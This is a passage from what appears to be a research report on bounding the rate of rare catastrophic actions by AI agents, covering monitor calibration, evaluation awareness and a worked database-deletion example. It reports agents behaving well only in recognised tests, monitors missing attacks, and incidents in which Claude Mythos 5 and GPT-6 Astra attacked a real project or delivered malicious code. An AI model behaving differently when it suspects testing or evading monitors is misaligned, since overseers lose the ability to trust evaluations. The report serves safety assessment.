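This allows the data to change in response to earlier results, but it needs other assumptions: updates use only past rounds, the failure rate rises as the threshold loosens, and any drift is limited. The guarantee covers only failures that the checking program can detect. In 480 replayed streams with error budgets of 5% to 30%, the failure rate never exceeded the budget. It also stayed within budget in 16 deliberately difficult orderings of the data, but in nine of those the method released no answers. That contradicts the abstract, which presents the method as releasing answers in every setting.

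The method isn't practical for very rare failures. With Khosravi and Huo's formula for the stakes and a 5% error probability, certifying a 5% budget takes about 2,200 answers without a failure. Certifying a budget of one in a million would take about six trillion, because the stakes shrink with the budget. The largest stakes they allow would reduce this to about six million, but a single failure would then wipe out all the evidence. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses bets more modestly, to raise an alarm when an agent's measured risk exceeds its target. Checking the alarm after every tool call doesn't raise the overall chance of a false alarm.

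*Extreme conformal prediction*, the method of Pasche and colleagues, can target error rates below the 1/(n + 1) floor. It fits a generalised Pareto tail to the highest calibration scores, estimates the threshold from the fitted curve, and uses the upper end of a confidence interval for that threshold to allow for error in the fit. In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases and 50 scores in the tail, the researchers targeted error rates as low as 1 in 100,000, about a hundredth of the floor. The most conservative version met its target in nearly every setting, although in the hardest one the calculation had numerical problems in 85% of repetitions.

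Pasche and colleagues also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern, using intervals that the flow should exceed on one day in 10,000. The ordinary conformal method gave infinite intervals, while theirs gave finite ones that met the target over 38 years of test data. But correct intervals would be exceeded only about 1.4 times in 38 years, and if the true rate were twice the target, there would still be a 23% chance of at most one exceedance, assuming independent days. They acknowledge that their method gives up the finite-sample guarantee, and that nobody can bound a quantile beyond the data without further assumptions.

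### Setting an alarm

Conformal methods are most useful for setting the threshold at which a monitor stops an agent or calls a person. Harmless episodes are plentiful, so a company can calibrate the false alarm rate on a million of them and recalibrate whenever usage changes. The episodes need little labelling, because if one in 100,000 contains the harmful action, a million include about ten, which barely move a threshold that allows 1,000 false alarms. If the company wants a false alarm rate too low to calibrate directly from its data, fitting a tail to the monitor's scores is a reasonable risk, because people will see any excess alarms and can correct the threshold.

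Controlling a monitor's false-alarm rate does not ensure that it catches anything. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, a monitor trained for the task caught nearly all harmful answers, while a general-purpose one caught fewer than 80% of successful attacks. Gao tested a monitor that reads a model's activations to predict whether an agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms had false-alarm rates of 19% to 20% on new cases.

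A company can instead calibrate the monitor on harmful episodes to limit the share it misses. This takes few examples because the target is a share of harmful episodes, not of all episodes. With 59 independent examples and an alarm threshold just below their lowest score, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses at most 5% of such episodes. If separate tests have shown with 95% confidence that the agent's rate of harmful episodes is below 3 in 10,000, and every alarm stops the action in time, the rate of uncaught harmful episodes is below 1.5 in 100,000. The confidence in this combined bound is at least 90%, because each of the two bounds behind it has a 5% chance of being wrong.

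The hardest condition to meet is that the 59 examples must be exchangeable with the harmful episodes that will occur in use. The examples would probably come from planted failures or older models, and the results from Anthropic's monitor showed how much detection can vary between models.

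## When the agent can tell it is being tested

Suppose two agents each complete 100,000 test episodes without a catastrophic action. One never takes the action. The other takes it in one real session in 1,000, but never in an episode it can recognise as a test. If every test is recognisable, both agents are certain to produce a clean record, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the record doesn't change the odds between them, however many tests of the same kind we run. The upper bound of 3 in 100,000 is still correct, but only for episodes that the agent can recognise as tests.

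When two explanations predict the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*. Rarity is an easier problem because a large enough sample overcomes it.

*Evaluation awareness* is an agent's ability to tell tests from real use, whether or not its behaviour changes as a result. An agent might behave differently in tests without planning to deceive anyone, for example because it has learned different habits for the tidy file systems of tests and the messy ones of real companies.

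### What the impossibility result assumes

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a formal version of this problem from three assumptions:

- The tester observes the agent in only a finite set of situations.
- The agent can make its behaviour depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested.
- At least two possible agents behave identically in all the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

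So no test confined to those situations can distinguish the two agents. The proof is short because assuming that two such agents exist already assumes most of the conclusion. The theorem doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce an agent that behaves well only in tests.

In one simulation, an agent must cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed nine times and the other failed eight times. In deployment, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of episodes and the other in 48.4%. The second agent's eight test failures give a 95% upper bound of 1.4 in 10,000, which is more than 3,000 times lower than its deployment failure rate.

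Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to output one harmless label when its system prompt described an evaluation and another when it described deployment. With the exact system prompts used in training, the model chose the right label every time, even for new requests. With reworded system prompts, it was right in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Two thirds of those outputs contained no valid label, and all but one of the 960 valid labels were the evaluation label, whichever setting the prompt described.

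The model had therefore learned to react to particular wording rather than to recognise tests. The result shows a developer can easily train such a switch on purpose, but it is weak evidence that one would arise by accident. A tester could also have exposed this switch by rewording the prompt.

Despite the theorem, tests can still find failures and bound their rate in situations like the tested ones. To go further, a tester can remove the signals that reveal a test, observe real use, or collect evidence other than behaviour, such as the model's internal activations. Santos-Grueiro favours examining the model's internals but does not claim that present tools are good enough.

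If the guarantee rests on information theory alone, the signals must be removed almost completely. Let I be the information, in nats, that the agent's observations give about whether it is in a test, with tests and real use equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). An observation that fully reveals the setting carries 0.69 nats. Using this bound to guarantee that the rates differ by no more than 1 in 10,000 requires I to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats, and nobody could measure it that precisely.

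### Dividing the bound by u

A tester can still calculate how much recognition would weaken a bound. Suppose the agent takes the catastrophic action only when it takes the episode for real, and it takes a share u of the test episodes for real. If its rate in real use is p, its rate in the tests is up. Setting the chance of n clean tests to 5% gives

(1 − up)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ 3/(un).

With 100,000 clean episodes and u = 0.05, only about 5,000 episodes count as evidence, so the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁴ rather than the 3 × 10⁻⁵ it would be if all of them counted. If u is zero, the tests give no bound on the rate in real use.

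This is a worst case, because an agent might only become more careful when it suspects a test. Let κ be its rate in the tests it recognises, divided by its rate in episodes it takes for real. The bound is then

p ≈ 3/(n[u + (1 − u)κ]).

The table gives this bound for 100,000 clean episodes, in events per 100,000.

| Share of tests taken for real (u) | Never acts in recognised tests (κ = 0) | Acts a tenth as often (κ = 0.1) | Acts half as often (κ = 0.5) |
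|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 21 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 28 | 5.9 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 30 | 6.0 |

Even a κ slightly above zero partly makes up for a small u, because the recognised tests still provide some evidence. But a clean test can't reveal κ for the catastrophic action. Measuring κ on milder misbehaviour is risky, since an agent might hide only the actions that would get it withdrawn. A safety claim should therefore use κ = 0 unless there is good evidence for a higher value.

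Dividing by u also assumes that the agent recognises dangerous tasks as tests no more often than harmless ones. Suppose it mistakes half of all tests for real tasks, but only 1% of those in which it could delete a production database. The relevant u is then 0.01, and the bound is 3 × 10⁻³ instead of 6 × 10⁻⁵. The tester therefore has to measure u on tasks where the agent could do such damage.

Another assumption is that the agent judges each episode separately. If all the tests share one software environment, the agent might recognise either all of them or none. If there is a 95% chance that it recognises them all and therefore behaves safely, the chance of a clean record is at least 95% whatever the true rate is. No number of episodes in that environment can then give a useful 95% bound on the rate.

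The formula also assumes that the agent recognises every real episode as real. If it recognises only a share v of them, the bound becomes 3v/(un). In ordinary use, v is probably close to 1, since OpenAI found signs of test awareness in only 0.76% of its internal coding traffic.

Finally, u is itself an estimate. If a tester could establish that the agent mistook 10 of 200 test episodes for real ones, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% lower limit of about 2.7%. Using that limit raises the bound from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻³, with a combined confidence of at least 90%.

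### Why mentions of testing do not give u

Developers usually measure recognition by having another model search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned testing so often. But the share of runs without such a remark can be much higher or lower than u.

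*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026, compared models' unprompted mentions that they might be in a test with their ability to recognise tests when asked. Four models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The study found no confirmed sabotage. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively.

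Those counts include passing and hypothetical remarks. The models often went on to do the task and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real, so some runs with a remark belong in u. GPT-5's rate was zero, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

The more dangerous error occurs when a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's figures for two successive Claude models. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the share of runs in which the model spontaneously mentioned being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but the share of tests it identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Our estimate of u would have risen from 89% to 98% if we had used the share of runs without a mention, but fallen from 88% to 55% if we had used the answers given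 afterwards.

The answers given afterwards don't give u either, because the question raises the possibility of a test and the model may work out the answer only when asked. At best, the two measurements suggest a range for u, and the true value could lie outside it.

### Changing what the model believes

Experiments that change a model's belief about being tested give more direct evidence, because they compare its behaviour with and without the belief. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation. For almost all the models, the note increased mentions of testing and reduced the bias, in most cases greatly. However, the note also said the prompt was designed to test the model's behaviour, which may have worked partly as a request to be careful.

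*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the opposite change in belief and found no such effect. The researchers suppressed the internal direction associated with test awareness in two models, and self-preservation did not increase in either. They couldn't steer Claude 4.5 Haiku, which mentioned testing most often (42.6%) and had a low self-preservation score, so the result is missing for a model where it would have been especially useful.

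Earlier work cited by Donnelly and colleagues is divided too. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, but Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so a tester can't assume that one agent's value of κ applies to another.

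*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that steering vectors derived from training on a narrow task can cause misbehaviour across unrelated tasks. Those vectors had nothing to do with test awareness, but the finding means that misbehaviour after steering may have been caused by the steering, rather than being something the agent had been hiding. A tester should also steer the agent by the same amount in unrelated directions and check whether the misbehaviour still appears.

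### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real

In October 2026, the institute replayed its July incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project during a security test. It summarised the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Järviniemi and colleagues give the details. Mythos 5 had often described the project's maintainer as simulated, so the researchers wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real.

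Mythos 5 was continuing a long task from a summary of its earlier work. Researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the attack would have real consequences. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with another model simulating the responses of its tools. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When asked directly, it mostly stated that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

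If we treat the 25 runs as independent, the 95% lower limit on the attack rate is 89%. Mythos 5 was not simply ignoring the summary, because a further section telling it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 in 25. Its stated belief may be partly a result of the attack, since it more often said, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. In 18 of the 25 runs, a model that reviewed only the tool results judged that they suggested the maintainer was real. An agent's answer can change within an episode, so "takes the episode for real" is a simplification.

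The experiment varied whether the *target* was real, but not whether the model thought its alignment was being tested. An agent that thinks nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it would in deployment, so its test results would overstate the danger. But if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, it may hold back, and the results would understate the danger.

Both patterns may be present in a larger set of tests that Järviniemi and colleagues ran on 100 simulated security challenges. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 32% of runs, although it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver such code in 60% of runs, and it raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2%. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

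The newer Claude models did much better, with rates of 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. They were also much more aware that their alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute over whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. The institute is more cautious in its own report, where it concludes that it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

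Opus 5.5 had three clean runs on each of the 100 challenges. Counting each challenge once gives an upper bound of 3% on its rate of attempted delivery. If it believed only one challenge in 20 was real (u = 0.05) and never attacked in the others, dividing by u raises the bound to 59%, almost the same as the rate observed for Mythos 5.

An agent can also have a clean record because the attack was too difficult. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery either, but it mostly said it stopped because of practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. Misbehaviour is harder to dismiss than a clean record. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation, because models have written the same thing while attacking real people.

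### Making the tests more realistic

Raising u from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the bound as much as running ten times as many episodes. Souly and colleagues tried to raise u by copying the tools and message format of Claude Code, a coding agent that their own staff used. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one from a simulation of similar tasks, and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

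The same models could usually pick out the sabotage scenarios, often citing the high stakes and sensitive subject matter, which realistic tools can't disguise. Souly and colleagues distinguish this *task-driven* awareness from *environment-driven* awareness, which comes from implausible users or tool responses. Task-driven awareness is the harder problem when testing for catastrophic actions, because the tasks that matter most also look the most suspicious.

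The agent's suspicion matters less if the tasks that arouse it also occur in real use. An agent that becomes suspicious whenever it finds an unguarded administrator password will be just as suspicious when a real user leaves one unguarded. In the formula 3v/(un), u and v are then equal, so it reduces to 3/n. A test therefore needs to make the agent only as suspicious as the same situation would in real use, and doesn't have to convince the agent that it is real. Replaying real conversations comes closest to this, but it can't supply dangerous situations that users have not yet encountered.

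Testers also have to be careful about how they make a test less recognisable. In these evaluations, the model running the test could rewind a conversation and try again if the agent voiced suspicion. This can select for conversations in which the agent is suspicious but doesn't write it down. Souly and colleagues expect the effect to be minor with current models, but it would grow if testers optimised harder against visible suspicion.

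### Looking inside the model

If an agent's internal activations showed which test episodes it believed were real, a tester could count only those and apply the rule of three. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether current methods can identify such episodes. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. They used the symbol as the correct label and tested how well three families of methods could predict it from the activations.

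Accuracy here is the chance that a method scores a random episode with the symbol higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best linear probe, which looks for a single direction in the activations, had a median of 0.66 over four sets of prompts. The best version of a method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72, and a model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. On one of the four sets, all three were close to guessing.

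This should have been a fairly easy case, because the model relied on obvious cues. It produced the symbol on 99.7% of multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, but almost never on agent tasks, even when told that it was being evaluated. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents, but they suggest that testers shouldn't yet use such readings to estimate u.

Changing the activations didn't reliably remove recognition either. Steering the model towards deployment lowered the symbol's frequency from 5% to 0.2% on requests from the harmful-behaviour benchmark HarmBench, but only to 90.6% on MMLU. A tester who steers an agent and then sees a clean record can't assume that u has become 1.

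### Reviewing real use

A random sample of real episodes avoids the need to estimate u, because the claim is about the agent's behaviour in real episodes. If people review 5,000 of them and find no catastrophic action, the upper bound is 6 × 10⁻⁴, the same as from 100,000 clean tests with u = 0.05. The usual conditions about independence and missed events still apply. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) shows that some models can keep an action to a very low rate set by someone else, so the number of episodes observed is decisive.

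Real use can also reveal behaviour that short tests miss. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review of its Mythos Preview model before using it more widely within the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. Automatic screening, like the scan of test and training records in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), can make such reviews much larger.

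The main drawback is that any harm found this way has already happened. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers need about 300,000 real episodes without a catastrophic action. An agent exactly at that limit would take three catastrophic actions on average in that many episodes. A company can reduce the damage by starting with users whose systems are easy to restore, but the bound then applies only to those users, and the agent may behave differently on systems that are harder to restore.

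## A complete assessment worked through

Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent and wants to know how often it will delete a production database without being told to. The company draws 400 tasks at random from last month's sessions with the previous version, runs the new agent 50 times on each, and finds no such deletions in the 20,000 episodes. It expects 10 million real episodes a month and will tolerate one expected deletion a month, so the rate can be at most 1 in 10 million per episode.

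If the episodes were independent, the rule of three would give a bound of 3/20,000. Each correction from the earlier sections raises it.

| Correction, added to those above it | Upper bound on the rate | Deletions a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent episodes) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,500 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.1 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 8,900 |
| Detector finds 80% of deletions | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 11,000 |
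| Agent takes only a fifth of the tests for real | 5.5 × 10⁻³ | 55,000 |

With n episodes, m runs of each task, an intraclass correlation of ρ, a detector sensitivity of s and a share u of tests that the agent takes for real, the whole calculation is

p ≈ 3 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (n s u) = 3 × 5.9 / (20,000 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻³.

This upper bound is 55,000 times the tolerance. On this evidence alone, the company can't rule out about 75 deletions an hour.

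Correcting for correlation raises the bound more than any other correction. The final bound would be 1.5 × 10⁻² at ρ = 0.3, and 4.7 × 10⁻², or 470,000 deletions a month, if each task were counted only once. If some kinds of task become twice as common next month, the bound could double.

Multiplying the corrections together is cautious. It is right if detection and recognition depend on the task, so that the agent recognises either all 50 runs of a task as tests or none of them. If detection and recognition vary independently from run to run, missed detections and recognised tests mostly remove repeat events that carried little information anyway. The tester would then see events at a rate of 0.16p, with a correlation of only 0.016 between them. The design effect would fall from 5.9 to 1.8 and the bound to 1.7 × 10⁻³, or 17,000 deletions a month. A tester who doesn't know which case is closer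 to the truth should use the product. Even the product's bound is too low if all the tests share an environment that the agent either recognises or doesn't.

### Sharing the 5% error allowance

The 3 in the formula assigns the whole 5% error probability to the clean record, as if s and u were known exactly. Suppose the 80% comes from a detector that found 160 of 200 planted deletions, and the 20% from a study in which the agent believed 100 of 500 tests were real. Both figures could be too high by chance, so each needs a lower confidence limit, and the 5% has to be split between those two limits and the clean record.

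The tester might allow a 3% chance of error in the limit from the clean record and 1% in each of the other two limits. The factor of 3 in the bound then becomes ln(1/0.03), or about 3.5. The 99% lower limits are about 73% for the detector and 16% for the share of tests the agent takes for real use. The bound rises to 8.9 × 10⁻³, or 89,000 deletions a month. The chance that at least one of the three limits is wrong is at most 5%, however the errors are related.

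The exact split of the allowance matters little, provided the tester chooses it before seeing the results. Giving each part a third would raise the bound to 1.0 × 10⁻². The size of the supporting studies matters more. If the same percentages had come from 50 planted deletions and 100 tests, the bound under the original split would be 1.4 × 10⁻².

This calculation allots none of the 5% error probability to the correlation, ρ. If the company estimated ρ by rerunning old failures, it would have to allot part of the 5% to the upper limit on ρ. Otherwise, ρ = 0.1 is an assumption, and the 95% confidence level holds only if that assumption is true.

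### What the rare-event methods could add

The company can't realistically meet its tolerance by direct sampling. Even with a new task for every episode, it would need about 190 million clean episodes if the detector and the level of test recognition stayed the same. At ten minutes each, they would take roughly 3,600 years of running time.

How much the other methods help depends on how the risk is spread across tasks. A rate of 1 in 10 million could mean that every task carries that risk, or that one task in 5 million leads to a deletion half the time. Importance sampling and splitting are suited to the first case. Suppose importance sampling showed that none of the 400 tasks has an elicitation probability above one in a billion. By the rule of three, up to 0.75% of all tasks could still have a higher probability, and the sample puts no limit on how much higher. Without an assumption about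 those tasks, the company would still have to examine 30 million tasks.

Splitting could in principle give a bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, as in the earlier six-level example, which is below the tolerance. But that bound would cover only deletions that pass through the levels, on tasks like the ones tested. For deletions by other routes, the 20,000 episodes could not give a bound below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, even if they were all independent.

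Extrapolation addresses the tasks outside the sample, and it can use elicitation probabilities measured by importance sampling. But here it would have to go from 400 tasks to 10 million, a factor of 25,000. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over a factor of at most 900, and on average their forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by a factor of about 50.

A monitor calibrated on 59 examples of deletions, as described earlier, would cut the bound on completed deletions twentyfold. Closing the whole gap this way would require a monitor that misses no more than one deletion in 55,000, and demonstrating that miss rate would take about 165,000 examples. Betting methods don't help here, because their bound applies only to the tasks that were run.

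| Method | Quantity estimated | Access needed | Lowest rate tested | Key assumption | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Rate over the tasks drawn | Ability to run the agent | About 3/n | Independent episodes that resemble real use | Bound too low |
| Replay of real conversations (Williams and colleagues) | Rate per reply after release | Private user traffic and the new model | About 1 in 100,000 | Same users, same software | Either; once 21 times too low |
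| Importance sampling with steered activations (Angell and colleagues) | Elicitation probability of one prompt | Activations and token probabilities | About 1 in 10,000 | Steering reaches every harmful route | Too low |
| Importance sampling with a retrained copy (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*) | Elicitation probability of one prompt | The model's parameters | 1 in a billion | The training signal covers every route | Too low |
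| Weighted ensemble splitting (Liu and colleagues) | Elicitation probability of one prompt | Partial outputs, and activations for the best version | About 1 in 100,000 | Early signs predict later harm | Too low in most runs |
| Splitting over activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Share of random inputs that produce a given token | Activations | 1 in a billion | The fitted distribution matches real activations | Either; sometimes far too low |
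| Gumbel-tail extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Highest elicitation probability among many tasks | Token probabilities or many runs | 1 in 90,000 queries | The tail continues in a straight line | Too low if new kinds of task appear |
| Conformal threshold | An alarm threshold for a chosen error rate | A monitor's scores on labelled cases | About 1/(n + 1) | New cases are exchangeable with old ones | More errors than the target if use changes |

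The two entries at one in a billion come from harmless events, such as a particular word appearing in a short text. None of these methods has a track record near that rate on an agent with tools.

The company can get further by changing how it tests and deploys the agent.

| Change, added to those above it | Bound on deletions a month |
|---|---|
| None | 55,000 |
| 20,000 different tasks, each run once | 9,400 |
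| Only 1% of sessions allow database deletion, and all tests come from these | 94 |
| A monitor stops at least 95% of deletions in time | 4.7 |
| The agent is no more suspicious in tests than in real use | 0.94 |

The last figure just meets the tolerance, but it allows a 5% chance of error for the clean record and another 5% for the monitor. Splitting a single 5% equally between them raises the figure to 1.4, before accounting for uncertainty about the detector. The permission rule lowers the estimate by a factor of 100, more than any other change. That reduction is lost if the agent finds a credential that lets it delete a database in the other 99% of sessions.

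Early real use is also informative, because customers will notice a missing production database. At a rate of 5.5 × 10⁻³, there would be a 99.6% chance of at least one deletion in the first 1,000 sessions. If there are none, the bound is 3 × 10⁻³, tighter than the one from 20,000 tests, provided the sessions are independent and typical of later use. Three months at full scale without a deletion would lower the bound to the tolerance.

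### Checking an estimator before trusting it

A tester should try a rare-event method on events with known probabilities before relying on it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that some earlier comparisons lacked this check because their reference values came from very few observed events, another model's judgement, or scores with no independent measurement of the tail.

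Good reference values take a lot of computation. The ones that Parulekar and Liu used rest on 4.3 billion random inputs, in which an event with a probability of one in a billion should occur about four times. That gives a relative standard error of 48%, which is tolerable because the methods they were comparing had much larger errors. But an agent's episode takes far more computation than one token from a small model. Measuring a harmless action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% would take the company a million episodes, 50 times as many as its whole test. The company can check a method on its own agent at about that rate, but then has to assume that the method also works at 1 in 10 million.

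The next choice is how to measure the errors. In the earlier example of an importance sampling proposal that missed the main route to a deletion, the true probability was one in a million and nearly every study reported a tenth of that. The relative squared error, averaged over all possible studies, is about 810,000, because one study in a million reports a probability of 0.9. A tester who repeats the study 100 times will almost certainly miss that rare result and compute an average relative squared error of 0.81. This is only slightly better than the error of 1 for an estimator that always answers zero.

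*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* therefore uses a *quantile log error*, the number of orders of magnitude from the true value within which 95% of repeated estimates fall. In the example this error is 1, which correctly describes what a tester would get. The factor of about 15 mentioned earlier for GPT-2 corresponds to an error of 1.2. If the company could rely on the same accuracy, it would need an estimate below about 6 × 10⁻⁹ to be reasonably sure of meeting its tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

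The tester needs estimates for many events, including some that can happen in several ways, because repeated estimates for a single event may agree and still share the same error. Parulekar and Liu found that the error of their splitting method varied much more from one token to another than between repeated runs on the same token. They traced some of the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution of activations, and a mistake there affects every run.

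To rank methods across many events, the tester also has to combine the errors into one score. A *proper scoring rule* is a penalty that is lowest on average when the estimator reports its honest probability. Parulekar and Liu reject three ordinary measures:

- Squared error gives almost no weight to the rarest events. Answering 2 × 10⁻⁵ when the truth is 10⁻⁵ costs 10⁻¹⁰, while answering zero when the truth is 10⁻⁹ costs only 10⁻¹⁸.
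- Squared error on a logarithmic scale is infinite for an estimate of zero, treats underestimates and overestimates alike, and isn't proper.
- The Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used, is proper and penalises underestimates more, but it is also infinite at zero.

The logarithmic measure rewards dishonesty. Suppose a tester thinks an agent's rate is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸. The average is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is the right number for predicting how many databases will be lost. But under the logarithmic measure, the tester expects the best score from reporting 10⁻⁶, the answer halfway between the two exponents, which is 50 times too low.

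The replacement is the *shifted-power Bregman loss*. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the penalty is

∫ (from p to p̂) (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. Multiplying the result by p^(α − 2) makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same at every level of rarity. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high both receive a penalty of about 3. At α = 2, the penalty is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from ε, so it penalises underestimates more than overestimates. An optional weight increases the penalty for errors on the rarest events.

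Parulekar and Liu show that weighting by the true probability does not change the best answer when that probability is a fixed number. But the weighting can change the best answer when the estimator is uncertain about the probability. At α = 1.5, the weight makes the 10⁻⁸ case in the example count 100 times as much as the 10⁻⁴ case, and the best answer is 10⁻⁶ again. At α = 2, without the optional weight, every case counts equally and the best answer is 5 × 10⁻⁵. For a safety assessment, α = 2 therefore seems the better setting on both grounds. The tester should choose α before comparing the methods, since their ranking in this study reversed between the two settings.

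### How METR judged a real assessment

A company's risk assessment usually covers too many kinds of harm to reduce to one formula. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims in words. For example, it argues that severe and pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models. The limitations it lists include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes and the possibility that a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale.

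In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

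A reader can consistently accept the conclusion and doubt the methods. If the methods might have missed the danger, most of the confidence has to come from elsewhere, in this case from what the models can't yet do. The permission rule in the worked case is also a source of confidence outside the tests. Either argument can be good, but a more capable model could invalidate it without any change in the test results.

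Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

Two earlier reviews raised similar problems. In March, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which evaluation awareness may have reduced. In the formula for the worked case, s is sensitivity and u is evaluation awareness.

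In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It found that a staff survey cited in the report had too few respondents to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The equivalent in the worked case would be to count an episode with a lost log as clean. Counting one such episode as a deletion instead would raise the bound by 58%.

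METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It saw a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the company's assessment would then have missed.

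### What a report should state

Readers can repeat or dispute a bound only if the published assessment states:

- the event, defined so that a person or program can check it from the records, and how the assessors treated borderline cases and lost logs
- the target population and period, how the testers drew the tasks, and any kinds of real task they left out
- the number of tasks, the runs of each, and any templates, environments or memory that the episodes shared
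- the value of ρ, where it came from, and the bound at higher and lower values
- the detector's sensitivity, how many planted events it rests on, and how many unflagged episodes people read
- every choice of task, and every decision to stop or restart, that depended on earlier results
- the share of tests the agent took for real, how the testers measured it, and what they assumed about its behaviour in the others
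- for any rare-event method, its errors on events with known probabilities and the known routes to the harm that the testers checked
- how the assessors divided the 5%, and which inputs are assumptions with no error probability
- the bound as an expected number of events over the period of use, next to the number the company will tolerate
- what outside reviewers could see, and whether the company could veto or redact their findings
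- the changes to the model, its permissions or its users that would make the bound invalid
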